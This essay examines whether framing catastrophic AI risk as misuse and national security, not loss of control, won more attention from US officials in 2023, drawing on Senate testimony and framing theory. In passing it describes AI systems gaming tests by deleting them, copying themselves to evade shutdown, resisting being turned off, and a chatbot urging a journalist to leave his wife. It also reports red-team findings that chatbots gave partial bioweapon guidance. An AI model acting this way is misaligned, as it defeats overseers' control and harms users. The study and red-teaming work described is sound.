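# Misuse and national security as a route to official concern about catastrophic AI risk

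## What are misuse, loss of control and a national-security framing?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause, or help people to cause, harm on the scale of a pandemic or a war. It was a specialist subject until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. During 2023, researchers, company executives and campaigners took it to legislators and officials. They feared that people would use AI systems to make weapons or break into computers, and that humans would lose control of the systems. In hearings and briefings, many of them said more about weapons, hacking and China than about losing control. People have since made two claims about that choice. One is that officials listened to talk of weapons when they would not have listened to talk of uncontrollable AI. The other is that talk of weapons crowded out the worry about control.

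In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers try to separate "catastrophic" from "existential", terms people often use interchangeably. They sort crises by how well a state can respond. A catastrophe demands the highest level of state response and is at first unmanageable, with heavy losses of life or wealth. An existential event overwhelms every state and ends in the irreversible collapse of civilization or in human extinction.

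### Misuse, accidents and structure

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. For example, a would-be terrorist with no training in biology might ask a chatbot how to grow and spread a pathogen. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more the person can do with the AI system than with other tools, such as a search engine. Developers look for uplift by red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do harmful things.

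Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended. For example, someone asks a programming assistant to make software pass its tests, and the assistant deletes the tests.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, a company's AI agent might copy itself to computers in other countries and keep running there after staff switch off the original. Misalignment is the main suspected cause of loss of control, but either can happen without the other. A coding assistant that deletes the tests its code fails is misaligned, but people can still turn it off.

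Before 2023, analysts used a simpler division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described this as the prevailing approach and argued that it left a good deal out. An accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Misalignment falls into this category. Their examples of misuse were deepfakes for political disruption and drones that work as mobile bombs. They objected that analysts who use only these two categories look at the last step before the harm, at the person who abused the technology or the machine that failed.

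They added structural risk, which arises when AI changes the situation in which people act, so that even careful and well-meaning people make dangerous choices. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI makes it much easier to track missiles and submarines, a state may doubt that its own weapons would survive an attack, which gives it a reason to escalate early in a crisis. This can happen without anyone misusing an AI system or any AI system malfunctioning.

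What looks like an accident can also have structural causes. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. A loss of control could happen in a similar way if a laboratory rushing to beat a rival skipped the checks that would have caught the problem.

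This scheme is useful to governments because it connects each kind of risk to a different response. Officials try to prevent misuse by changing a malicious person's motives or cutting off their access, and to prevent accidents by making engineers more patient or more competent. Changing any one person's behavior does little to reduce structural risk. People worried about misuse also turn to fields such as biotechnology, where researchers have long dealt with dual-use discoveries, while people worried about accidents turn to machine-learning scientists. Security agencies already work on malicious people and their access to dangerous things, so addressing misuse extends what they already do.

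Some cases are hard to classify under this scheme. In a forum thread titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant placed negligence between the two categories, since a negligent developer does not intend the disaster, yet "accident" can make it sound like nobody's fault. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people do assign blame for accidents, citing the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The foreign-adversary argument is even harder to classify. It holds that rival states, above all China, would gain if the United States lost its lead in AI. People who make this argument usually have a hostile actor in mind, but the pressure it puts on American developers to move fast is what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structural risk.

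### Framing, and how an issue reaches officials

Communication scholars still start from the definition in Entman's *Framing* (1993), that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them more salient. In doing so, a speaker defines a problem, names its cause, passes a moral judgment and suggests a remedy. If a speaker describes AI to a legislator as a tool for terrorists, the cause is the terrorist and the remedy is to keep the tool from him. If the speaker describes AI as a system its makers cannot correct, the cause is the makers' methods and the remedy may be to slow the makers down.

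Entman illustrates the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who told people that a disease would kill 600 and offered a choice of programs. When they said that one program would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble. When they said that 400 would die under the same program, 22 percent chose it. Entman also drew a conclusion that bears on the claim about crowding out. A frame that calls attention to some aspects of a matter draws attention away from others, and what it omits may matter as much as what it includes.

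A national-security framing presents AI risk as a threat to the state from terrorists, criminals or rival powers, and therefore as work for security agencies. Agenda-setting theory helps explain its appeal. The political scientist John Kingdon defined an agenda as the list of subjects officials are paying serious attention to at a given time. On his account, which Mallinson (2024) sets out in a lecture, a subject reaches a decision only when three streams join: a recognized problem, favorable politics, and a solution, which may have been developed before anyone connected it to the problem. The textbook chapter *Agendas and Agenda Setting* adds a condition from the political scientists Roger Cobb and Charles Elder, that people must see the matter as falling within the authority of an existing part of government. For example, Congress took up concussions in the National Football League in 2016,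 and the issue faded once people questioned whether Congress had power over the league.

### Securitization

In 1998, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described a process they called securitization. Someone with standing presents an issue as an existential threat to something people value, and the issue moves out of ordinary politics, so that measures people would otherwise reject become acceptable. The theory involves an actor who makes the claim, the threat, the thing under threat (the "referent object"), the exceptional measures, and an audience. The claim is only an attempt at securitization until the audience accepts the issue as a security issue.

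Securitization can succeed on a false premise. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* opens with George W. Bush, who persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had stocks of easily deployable weapons of mass destruction. So if officials came to accept that AI could help people make bioweapons, that would not be evidence that it could. The article also distinguishes between an audience's moral support and a formal mandate. Tony Blair went to war in Iraq in 2003 with a formal mandate from Parliament but without the public's moral support.

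Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific organizations and the press. They found two ways of talking about AI as a security matter. Some speakers name an adversary, stress urgency and justify exceptional measures. Others describe diffuse future dangers and ask for precaution through something close to ordinary regulation. Defense and security bodies tended toward the first, and the Biden White House toward the second. The sample is small and the researchers chose it themselves, so the study is more a classification than a measurement, but it shows that "national security" can mean fairly different politics.

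They also distinguish threats to a nation from threats to humanity. Humanity is harder to protect, because no government acts on its behalf and protection depends on agreement among great powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think national fears can still benefit everyone. A state that makes its AI developers limit their models' biological capabilities to protect its own citizens also protects its neighbors. But a state that mainly fears a rival will win the AI race has reason to be less careful.

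### The spring of 2023

The two statements that made catastrophic AI risk a public subject appealed to the interests of humanity as a whole. One was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on March 22 that eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. This would have paused the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The signatories asked whether society should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and they also worried about propaganda and jobs. The letter does not mention terrorists, hackers or China.

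The second statement, a single sentence released on May 30, called for the world to treat the "risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble acknowledging that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. The statement does not explain how AI might cause extinction. Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (2023) reports that when a journalist asked Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, how it might happen, the pathways he listed included AI-made bioweapons deadlier than natural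 pathogens. Misuse was thus part of the case for extinction risk from the start, and was not substituted later to appeal to officials.

Many people answered that this was science fiction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the charge in the title of their AI Snake Oil article, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* identified the real threat as wrongful arrests, surveillance and housing discrimination. Narayanan did call the long-term worries valid, according to Techdirt, but said that people had used them to "divert attention from present harms", among which he counted information security. He was alleging that talk of runaway AI drew attention away from a security problem, rather than the reverse.

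Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued that the pause letter did not go nearly far enough, and that without an indefinite halt "literally everyone on Earth will die". On March 30, 2023, a reporter read that line to the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and asked whether she agreed that it did not sound good. The Independent reported that she and others in the room chuckled. The moment is often retold, but it is weak evidence, since she seems to have been laughing at the reporter's delivery as much as at the claim. Her answer is more informative. She said the administration had had a "comprehensive blueprint" since October, referring to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document concerned largely with discrimination, privacy and people's right to an explanation. Five days later, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press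 Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) announced a presidential meeting on what AI meant for "individuals, society, and national security".

The U.S. government already had agencies, laws and policies for many of the national-security threats that AI could worsen. The Department of Homeland Security had an office for countering weapons of mass destruction, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which deals with attacks on computer networks. Federal law had criminalized computer intrusion since the 1980s and possession of biological weapons since 1990. Congress had set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted 696 references to China in one of its reports. In October 2022 the Commerce Department had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips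 to Chinese buyers. Drexel and Withers wrote for CNAS that many catastrophic AI risks are variants of dangers that the U.S. government already ranks among its highest security priorities.

Nobody in Washington was responsible for dealing with loss of control. The closest thing to a policy on it was a voluntary risk-management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023, which covered the trustworthiness of AI in general. Misuse therefore met Cobb and Elder's condition far better than loss of control did. That is a reason to expect officials to prefer it, even if they made no judgment about which danger is larger. A security frame can still include loss of control. Drexel and Withers list it among the technical failures that could lead to catastrophe in a primer they wrote for security professionals.

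### Three questions that evidence can settle

The two claims, about winning attention and about crowding out, are too loose to test as they stand. They come apart into three questions.

**Did misuse get more official attention than loss of control?** Official attention here means the time, text, money or staff that legislatures and governments give to an issue. Transcripts show what senators asked about, published texts show what governments chose to name, and budgets show what they paid for. Counting words is not enough, because a single binding clause can outweigh twenty mentions in a preamble, and Entman warned against tallies that ignore how prominent each element is. Transcripts also reflect what witnesses raised, since senators will ask mainly about bioweapons if witnesses talk mainly about bioweapons. Showing that misuse won attention that misalignment could not therefore requires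 cases in which officials heard about both.

Most official attention to an issue doesn't become policy. According to *Agendas and Agenda Setting*, about 3 percent of the bills introduced in a given Congress become law. A legal duty on developers, an appropriation, or an office whose staff and powers survive a change of government would be strong evidence that attention to AI risk had become policy. Speeches and voluntary pledges are much weaker evidence. Some students of securitization have proposed treating a change in policy as the sign that an audience has accepted a threat, but *‘Securitization’ revisited* notes that this is difficult because policy changes by degrees. Timing matters too, because agencies that already worked on biological weapons and hacking might have turned to AI without any prompting from people worried about extinction.

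**Did loss of control lose attention as a result?** Displacement in the strict sense means that one concern loses official attention because another has taken its place. The cause is hard to establish. Good evidence would be a draft that dropped loss of control but kept misuse, or an agency whose remit narrowed in the same way, together with some account from the people involved of why it happened. A decline alone would not be enough, since a new administration, company lobbying or rivalry with China could each cause one. It would count against the claim if attention to both concerns rose together, or if officials who began with bioweapons went on to test models for signs of escaping control.

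Loss of control also had to have some attention before other concerns could displace it. An analyst wrote in HSToday, a homeland-security publication, that control was "not as prominent" in discussions of AI risk as accidents and misuse, and suggested that it might prove equally dangerous or more so. If the issue never got much attention, it cannot have lost much, though advocates might still have chosen not to raise it. The baseline for judging later changes is therefore the attention it had in the summer of 2023, when a Senate subcommittee took evidence on AI in July.

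## What did witnesses tell Congress in 2023, and what did senators take up?

Congress heard about AI-assisted weapons before the open letters made catastrophic AI risk a public subject. On February 28, 2023, three weeks before the pause letter, Jason Matheny testified to the House intelligence committee. Matheny is president of RAND, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. His testimony, *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), focused on two threats to national security, synthetic biology and AI.

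He gave a fuller account on March 8 to the Senate homeland security committee. Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, warned of new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation attacks and advanced biological weapons. He also explained why AI is hard for security agencies to handle. Private companies drive the technology and often work outside the government's security arrangements, and most people able to assess it work in industry. It advances faster than agencies can reorganize. It also leaves few of the traces that intelligence analysts use to tell harmless activity from hostile activity or to identify who was responsible.

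Most of Matheny's eight recommendations extended work agencies already did. He wanted Homeland Security's cyber red teams to keep up with AI, intelligence agencies to collect more on foreign AI developers, and the government to spend more on biodefense, because AI might help people design pathogens worse than any found in nature. He also suggested that officials consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what its owners use it for. That information would show the government who was training very large models, which would help it with loss of control as much as with weapons, but Matheny presented the idea as protection against theft and subversion. The closest he came to loss of control was a recommendation that federal buyers require measures to stop AI systems from "misbehaving due to accidents or adversaries".

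On April 19, Matheny (2023) told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that new cyber weapons and bioweapons kept him up at night (*Artificial Intelligence*). He thought the most likely source was a model stolen from the United States or built with American technology.

Matheny had long worried about extinction, and published a paper on reducing the risk of it in 2007. He had also run the intelligence community's advanced research agency and served on the National Security Council staff. In 2023 he testified about misuse to committees for intelligence, homeland security and the armed services, whose jurisdictions explain his choice of subject at least as well as a strategy of raising only his more respectable concerns. He gave the March testimony three weeks before Yudkowsky's warning drew chuckles at the White House, so the misuse case did not begin as a fallback.

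### Altman and Marcus in May

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew a much larger audience on May 16, when he appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of language models, and Christina Montgomery of IBM appeared with him. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023) describes the hearing, which lasted nearly three hours.

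Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, opened with a recording of what sounded like his own voice. Software had cloned it from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), published on the news site Tech Policy Press, the cloned voice complained about disinformation, inequality and the exploitation of personal data, but did not mention weapons or machines escaping control.

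Loss of control also came up. Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, quoted a sentence Altman had written years earlier, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own long-term nightmare, and asked about that. Altman answered the question about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He did not pick one, and no one in the exchange mentioned bioweapons.

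John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that some part of the AI community might use AI to kill everyone, on purpose or by accident, and to say what rules they would write. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, along with safety standards and outside audits. His example of a dangerous capability was a model's ability to copy itself and escape into the wild, which is a loss-of-control risk.

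These exchanges were a small part of the hearing. The law firm Akin Gump (2023) summarized members' worries for its clients as intellectual property, disinformation, consumer privacy, and economic and job security. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the panel, spoke of elections, jobs and security, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*.

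Senators were more receptive to the proposed remedies than to the fears behind them. A senator could support the remedies because of deepfakes without considering extinction. The law firm Pillsbury listed four senators from both parties who supported a federal AI agency: Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker. Montgomery disagreed with the agency idea and asked for rules on particular uses of AI instead. GeekWire's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reported that Altman wanted oversight to focus on the few companies, including his own, that could train the most powerful models.

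### Three written testimonies

On July 25 the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. All three had signed the extinction statement in May, so each could have testified about extinction as well as misuse.

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the risks by when he expected them. Short-term risks, such as bias, misinformation, and violations of privacy and copyright, were already present or about to be. Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when AI systems might be good enough at science and engineering that people could use them to cause large-scale destruction, above all with biology. Long-term risks would come as systems gained autonomy and became harder to control. At the extreme, a powerful enough system could threaten humanity.

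Amodei asked the senators to attend to the medium term, and gave biology its own section. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could help someone misuse biology. Some steps toward a weapon require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, which keeps most people from trying. Anthropic found that the models of the day could fill in some of the difficult steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, between July 2025 and July 2026, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place.

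He based his confidence on estimates that the number of chips used to train a model was increasing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became twice as efficient every year. Multiplied together, as he proposed, these figures imply growth of about six- to twentyfold a year. Because they measure only what goes into a model, his forecast also depends on two assumptions. The first is that more computing will let models handle the remaining steps toward a weapon as it did the earlier ones. The second is that attackers are held back by a lack of knowledge, rather than of laboratory skill or materials. Senators could not check either assumption from his testimony, because he described the study only in general terms and offered details in private briefings.

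Amodei also explained why he led with misuse. He considered that risk both near and severe, whereas long-term risks were too abstract and distant to approach easily through policy. He thought "it may be best to approach them indirectly", by working on more imminent dangers as practice. He openly told Congress that he believed the long-term risks were at least potentially real, while admitting that they might sound like science fiction. His testimony is rare direct evidence that an industry leader worried about both misuse and long-term risks put weapons first partly because they were easier to make policy about.

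His main proposal was a battery of tests that every new model would have to pass during development and before release. The tests would give top priority to misuse of biology, cyber systems and radiological materials, but could also measure whether autonomous systems were able to "escape control". In testimony better known for its warnings about bioweapons, he also said that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

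Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, gave misuse and loss of control more equal treatment. In his first scenario, someone uses an AI system as a weapon. Models built to design medicines could also design toxins, and non-experts had already coaxed GPT-4 into giving advice on pandemic-grade pathogens. His second scenario was unintended harm from an ordinary tool, such as a biased program for granting loans. His third was loss of control, which he thought could emerge in as little as a few years.

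He explained the third by comparing it to contracts. A company that hires a contractor cannot write down every circumstance in advance, so the contractor can follow the letter of the agreement and still defeat its purpose. People who give an AI system a goal face the same difficulty. A capable system might work out that it cannot achieve its goal if someone turns it off, and so resist being turned off. Its makers could patch each loophole as they found it, but with a powerful enough system they may get only a few chances.

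Bengio's argument makes it hard to separate misuse from loss of control. He argued that a system's competence is distinct from its goals, so a competent system is dangerous with a bad goal, whether a terrorist supplies the goal or a careless engineer specifies it badly. He proposed acting on the same four factors to reduce both dangers: who has access to a system, how well it is aligned, how capable it is, and what it can act on in the world. He also asked for classified research on defenses against "rogue AIs or AI-equipped bad actors".

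*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* is mainly about controlling AI. Russell had spent a decade on how people can keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves. He warned that building general-purpose AI without knowing how to control it could bring catastrophe "up to and including human extinction". In a footnote, he blamed films such as *Terminator* for making people worry that machines will become conscious. He wrote that the problem is competence, as it is when a human loses to a better chess program.

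Russell's own worry about language models was that they may absorb human goals in training. They learn to imitate human writing, and people write with goals, such as selling something or winning an argument. Nobody has a way to find out which goals a model has absorbed. His example was a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney, which nobody had misused in any ordinary sense. It spent pages telling the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and kept returning to the subject when he tried to discuss garden rakes. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length.

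He also mentioned weapons, but briefly. In his spoken statement he proposed that regulators remove from the market any system that breaks certain rules against acts ranging from defaming real people to helping terrorists build biological weapons. He wanted a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves.

Two of the three testimonies explained loss of control at length, and one gave a detailed warning about bioweapons. The bioweapons warning gave a narrow time frame and was said to be based on new, undisclosed research. Bengio estimated that human-level AI could arrive in anywhere from a few years to a couple of decades.

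### What the senators asked

Hendrix (2023) also published the whole July hearing, lightly edited, as *Transcript*. Four senators followed 19 lines of questioning, if each subject a senator pursued in a turn counts as one.

| Subject | Lines of questioning | Who asked |
|---|---|---|
| Elections and political deepfakes | 2 | Blumenthal, Klobuchar |
| Privacy and rights in personal data | 2 | Blackburn, Hawley |
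| Foreign rivals and the supply of chips | 2 | Hawley, Blumenthal |
| AI systems acting outside human control | 2 | Blumenthal |
| Misuse: expertise of those who test for it, open release of models | 2 | Blumenthal |
| Enforcement: private lawsuits, incident reports | 2 | Blumenthal |
| Corporate power | 1 | Hawley |
| Voice-cloning scams | 1 | Klobuchar |
| Rights over one's name, image and voice | 1 | Klobuchar |
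| Researchers' access to social media data | 1 | Klobuchar |
| Musicians and other creative workers | 1 | Blackburn |
| Low-paid AI workers in Kenya | 1 | Hawley |
| What Congress should do now | 1 | Hawley |

The count is rough. Hawley's questions about Chinese components and an invasion of Taiwan could be counted separately. Blumenthal's question about open release began with pornographic images made of people without their consent, and Bengio brought up bioweapons in his answer. A stricter count would leave only one question about weapons of mass destruction, on who should do the testing. But no reasonable count puts misuse or loss of control ahead of ordinary consumer and political worries.

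None of the eight lines of questioning in the first round was about weapons or control, although all three witnesses had just talked about one or both. Senators asked about elections, Google's stake in Anthropic, scams, rights over one's voice, research data, privacy and musicians. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and in his opening statement Russell had compared humanity's response to an out-of-office reply to an email from approaching aliens. Blumenthal liked the comparison, called the email a siren and said that people had to do something to control AI. He then observed that nothing focuses Congress's attention like an election, and asked each witness about threats to the 2024 vote.

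Hawley also talked about control, but his "true nightmare" was that two or three corporations would control AI, and he spent his first turn asking Amodei who owned Anthropic. On national security, he took up the first recommendation in Amodei's written testimony, to secure the AI supply chain. He asked where companies made the chips, whether the United States should ban Chinese components, and what would happen to AI production if Beijing took Taiwan. Amodei tried to turn the discussion toward foreign states or criminals stealing American models, and said that new chip plants would take five to seven years, while the "very scary applications" might be two or three years off. Hawley had adopted the security framing, but he saw China as the threat and did not ask about biology.

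Blumenthal asked all the questions about weapons or runaway systems, and he asked them after the first round. In an exchange specifically about loss of control, he noted that Anthropic had tested its Claude model for self-replication, and said Microsoft used the term "safety brakes" for the duty Russell proposed, which was to be able to shut a system down. He asked whether Congress should require them. Amodei agreed. He expected that at least once, and perhaps repeatedly, developers would wrongly conclude from testing that a system was safe, so they would need some way to recall it.

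Blumenthal asked directly about testing for biological misuse only once, near the end of the hearing. He said Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts while another company had apparently used graduate students, and asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei said yes, but cautioned that a fixed rule could go out of date as people learned which tests worked. Both questions were about what to write into a statute, and Blumenthal treated the two dangers as equally serious.

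### Two fears in one

Blumenthal discussed misuse and loss of control together. In his opening statement he said that "the science fiction image of an intelligence device out of control" "rivets" people's attention when he talks to them about AI. He imagined a device that replicates itself and might create pandemic-grade viruses, either because people had engineered it to or because of a mistake. He asked for research into countermeasures against autonomous systems, such as one programmed to resist being turned off.

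Blumenthal later said that superhuman AI made him think of a system that could, on its own, develop a pandemic virus, decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or decide that Washington's water supply should be contaminated. He wanted an agency that could develop countermeasures to harm from malicious people, errors by an AI system or "malign operation of AI itself". His examples combined Bengio and Russell's descriptions of systems that act for themselves with the virus Amodei had described.

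This refutes the simple version of the claim that officials were receptive only to warnings about misuse. A senator with the power to call hearings and draft bills repeated warnings about both misuse and runaway machines, and said runaway machines were what frightened his constituents. He said the dangers were no longer science fiction and discussed a legal requirement to deal with loss of control. Counting every mention of "virus" or "pandemic" in the transcript as a reference to misuse would misclassify several of his strongest statements about autonomous AI.

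A more modest version of the claim still holds. When Blumenthal argued that Congress had little time, he cited Amodei's forecast of severe biological dangers within about two years. He used the biology warning to show urgency and the fear of runaway systems to make the danger vivid. But he was only one senator, and an unusually interested one. The other three asked about neither danger, so the hearing is not evidence that misuse persuaded people who had been unmoved by loss of control.

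Amodei also took the indirect approach, openly using concern about nearer risks to argue for testing that could later cover more distant ones. Asked about countermeasures, he said that biological risks would probably come in two to three years and that risks from truly autonomous models might not come much later. When Hawley invited final recommendations, Amodei described testing as scaffolding that Congress could build for one danger and later extend to others, including an AI system's ability to copy itself.

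Accounts of the hearing differed. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) put the weapons in the headline, though its first sentence also mentioned AI overtaking human intelligence. Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023) placed biological weapons under longer-term risks to humanity, a category that Amodei had deliberately kept them out of. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, praised the senators and witnesses in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) for discussing existential risk substantively. The summary from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, began with election security.

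The senators would not take up a pause in AI development, which people worried about loss of control had been asking for since March. Blumenthal said some experts wanted one, but "I don't think it's gonna happen." He compared AI to a gold rush with too few law enforcers and proposed more enforcement. Nobody asked Amodei about his prediction that proper safety standards might slow the whole field.

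The subcommittee met again on September 12 to hear from Brad Smith of Microsoft, William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* notes that the hearing coincided with the formal introduction of a bill by Blumenthal and Hawley to deny AI companies immunity under Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. The overview in Tiber Creek Group's *Oversight of AI* (2023) lists accountability, content moderation, children's safety, national security, jobs, competition and intellectual property as topics, but not loss of control. That omission is weak evidence that national security displaced concern about loss of control, since the overview is only a summary and none of the three witnesses was known for warning about extinction.

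### Leach's study of six hearings

The subcommittee held six hearings under the title "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. The last three were about journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from all six to identify the ways of understanding AI that witnesses and senators shared. Leach used thematic analysis, labeling whole statements, usually about three lines long, and grouping the labels into recurring ideas.

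Three views stood out among witnesses and senators in 2023. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Russell, who warned most strongly on the panel about losing control of AI, put the value of success at $14 quadrillion or more, and Blumenthal spoke of curing cancer. Witnesses and senators also tended to treat AI as inevitable. Dally and Booker both said that the genie was out of the bottle, and Leach cites Blumenthal's dismissal of a pause as an example of a senator rejecting a policy because he assumed nobody could carry it out. The third view was what Leach calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building technology that carries American values and must stay ahead of China's. Chris Coons of Delaware worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values and wanted AI that strengthened open societies.

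Leach writes as a critic of the industry, treats "AI" as partly a marketing term, and describes language models as systems that copy patterns without understanding. Leach also draws on the political theorist Steven Lukes, who argued that power can work by shaping what people believe their interests to be. Leach set out to find framings favorable to industry, so finding them is not surprising. The evidence consists of examples chosen as representative, with no figures for how often each idea came up, and another researcher might have chosen differently.

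Leach's count of witnesses is also inconsistent. The description of the method and an appendix both give 21, but elsewhere Leach says that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants". The appendix supports the figure of ten only if one includes Marcus and Bengio, professors whom Leach also labels as tech industry. Ten of 16 would be a clear majority, but ten of 21 is just under half, which is weak support for the statement that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the industry.

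The study does not compare misuse with loss of control, so it cannot show whether attention to one reduced attention to the other. Leach argues that promises of future benefits led senators to neglect harms that AI already causes, such as scams and environmental damage. The July questions only partly fit that account. Klobuchar asked about a grandmother who empties her bank account after hearing a clone of her granddaughter's voice, and 10 of the 19 lines of questioning that day were about elections, scams, privacy, rights over one's voice, social media data, workers or corporate power.

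## How did the bioweapons warning reach the White House and the British government?

White House officials had already been briefed privately on biological weapons by July 2023, when senators asked almost nothing about them at public hearings. That April, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a dozen test tubes to the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, beside the West Wing. An AI chatbot had told him which ingredients to put in them, and those ingredients could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly.

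### The box of test tubes

Rocco Casagrande chaired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy on biological risk. He began working on language models in February 2023, after Anthropic asked Gryphon to red-team its models (Casagrande, 2023, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*). His team wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon. They asked each question at least ten times because a model gives different answers to the same question. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time.

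The team then put more than a dozen questions 10,000 times to versions of the models that simulated those of several months or a year earlier. The older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a study a year earlier would probably have found little risk, and that models able to help an attacker might be available within a year. Like Amodei's forecast to the Senate, the warning was mostly about the trend. The dates suggest that this was the six-month study Amodei described to senators in July.

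No official record of the April briefing is public. Journalists reconstructed it later, and their versions conflict. The first, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), appeared 16 months after the briefing. *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a chemist's blog post, quotes more of that article. In Bloomberg Law's version, Anthropic's Claude suggested the pathogen and gave tips on buying the materials, and Anthropic left Casagrande free to brief the government. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), bought the synthetic DNA, and Casagrande put the box together. In the other version, a New York Times investigation reprinted as The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), Esvelt put the questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT and packed the box himself, and a colleague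 took it to the White House.

Esvelt and Casagrande may have used both chatbots. The accounts agree that the meeting took place and that Esvelt helped prepare it. Casagrande did not mention the meeting in his written statement to the Senate that December.

The box Casagrande brought was weaker evidence than it looked. The materials were not infectious without skilled laboratory work, and professional scientists had chosen and ordered them, so officials could not learn from the box what a novice would manage or whether a search engine would have served as well. Chemjobber wrote that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak or a strawberry plant, and thought a university library would be more useful to someone who wanted a weapon. The box did show that suppliers would ship the ingredients, so Chemjobber was too dismissive in that respect, but they would also have shipped them to a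 buyer who had never used a chatbot. Governments can address this gap in supply controls by having suppliers screen their orders, a remedy officials already understood.

A podcast note for Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* credits the "stunt" with alerting White House officials to the danger. It may have alarmed them, but Matheny had been warning congressional committees about AI and engineered pathogens since February. In London that November, Vice President Kamala Harris used the language of the extinction statement to describe misuse, saying that AI-enabled bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity" (quoted in CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks*, 2024). No public source links her remark to the box.

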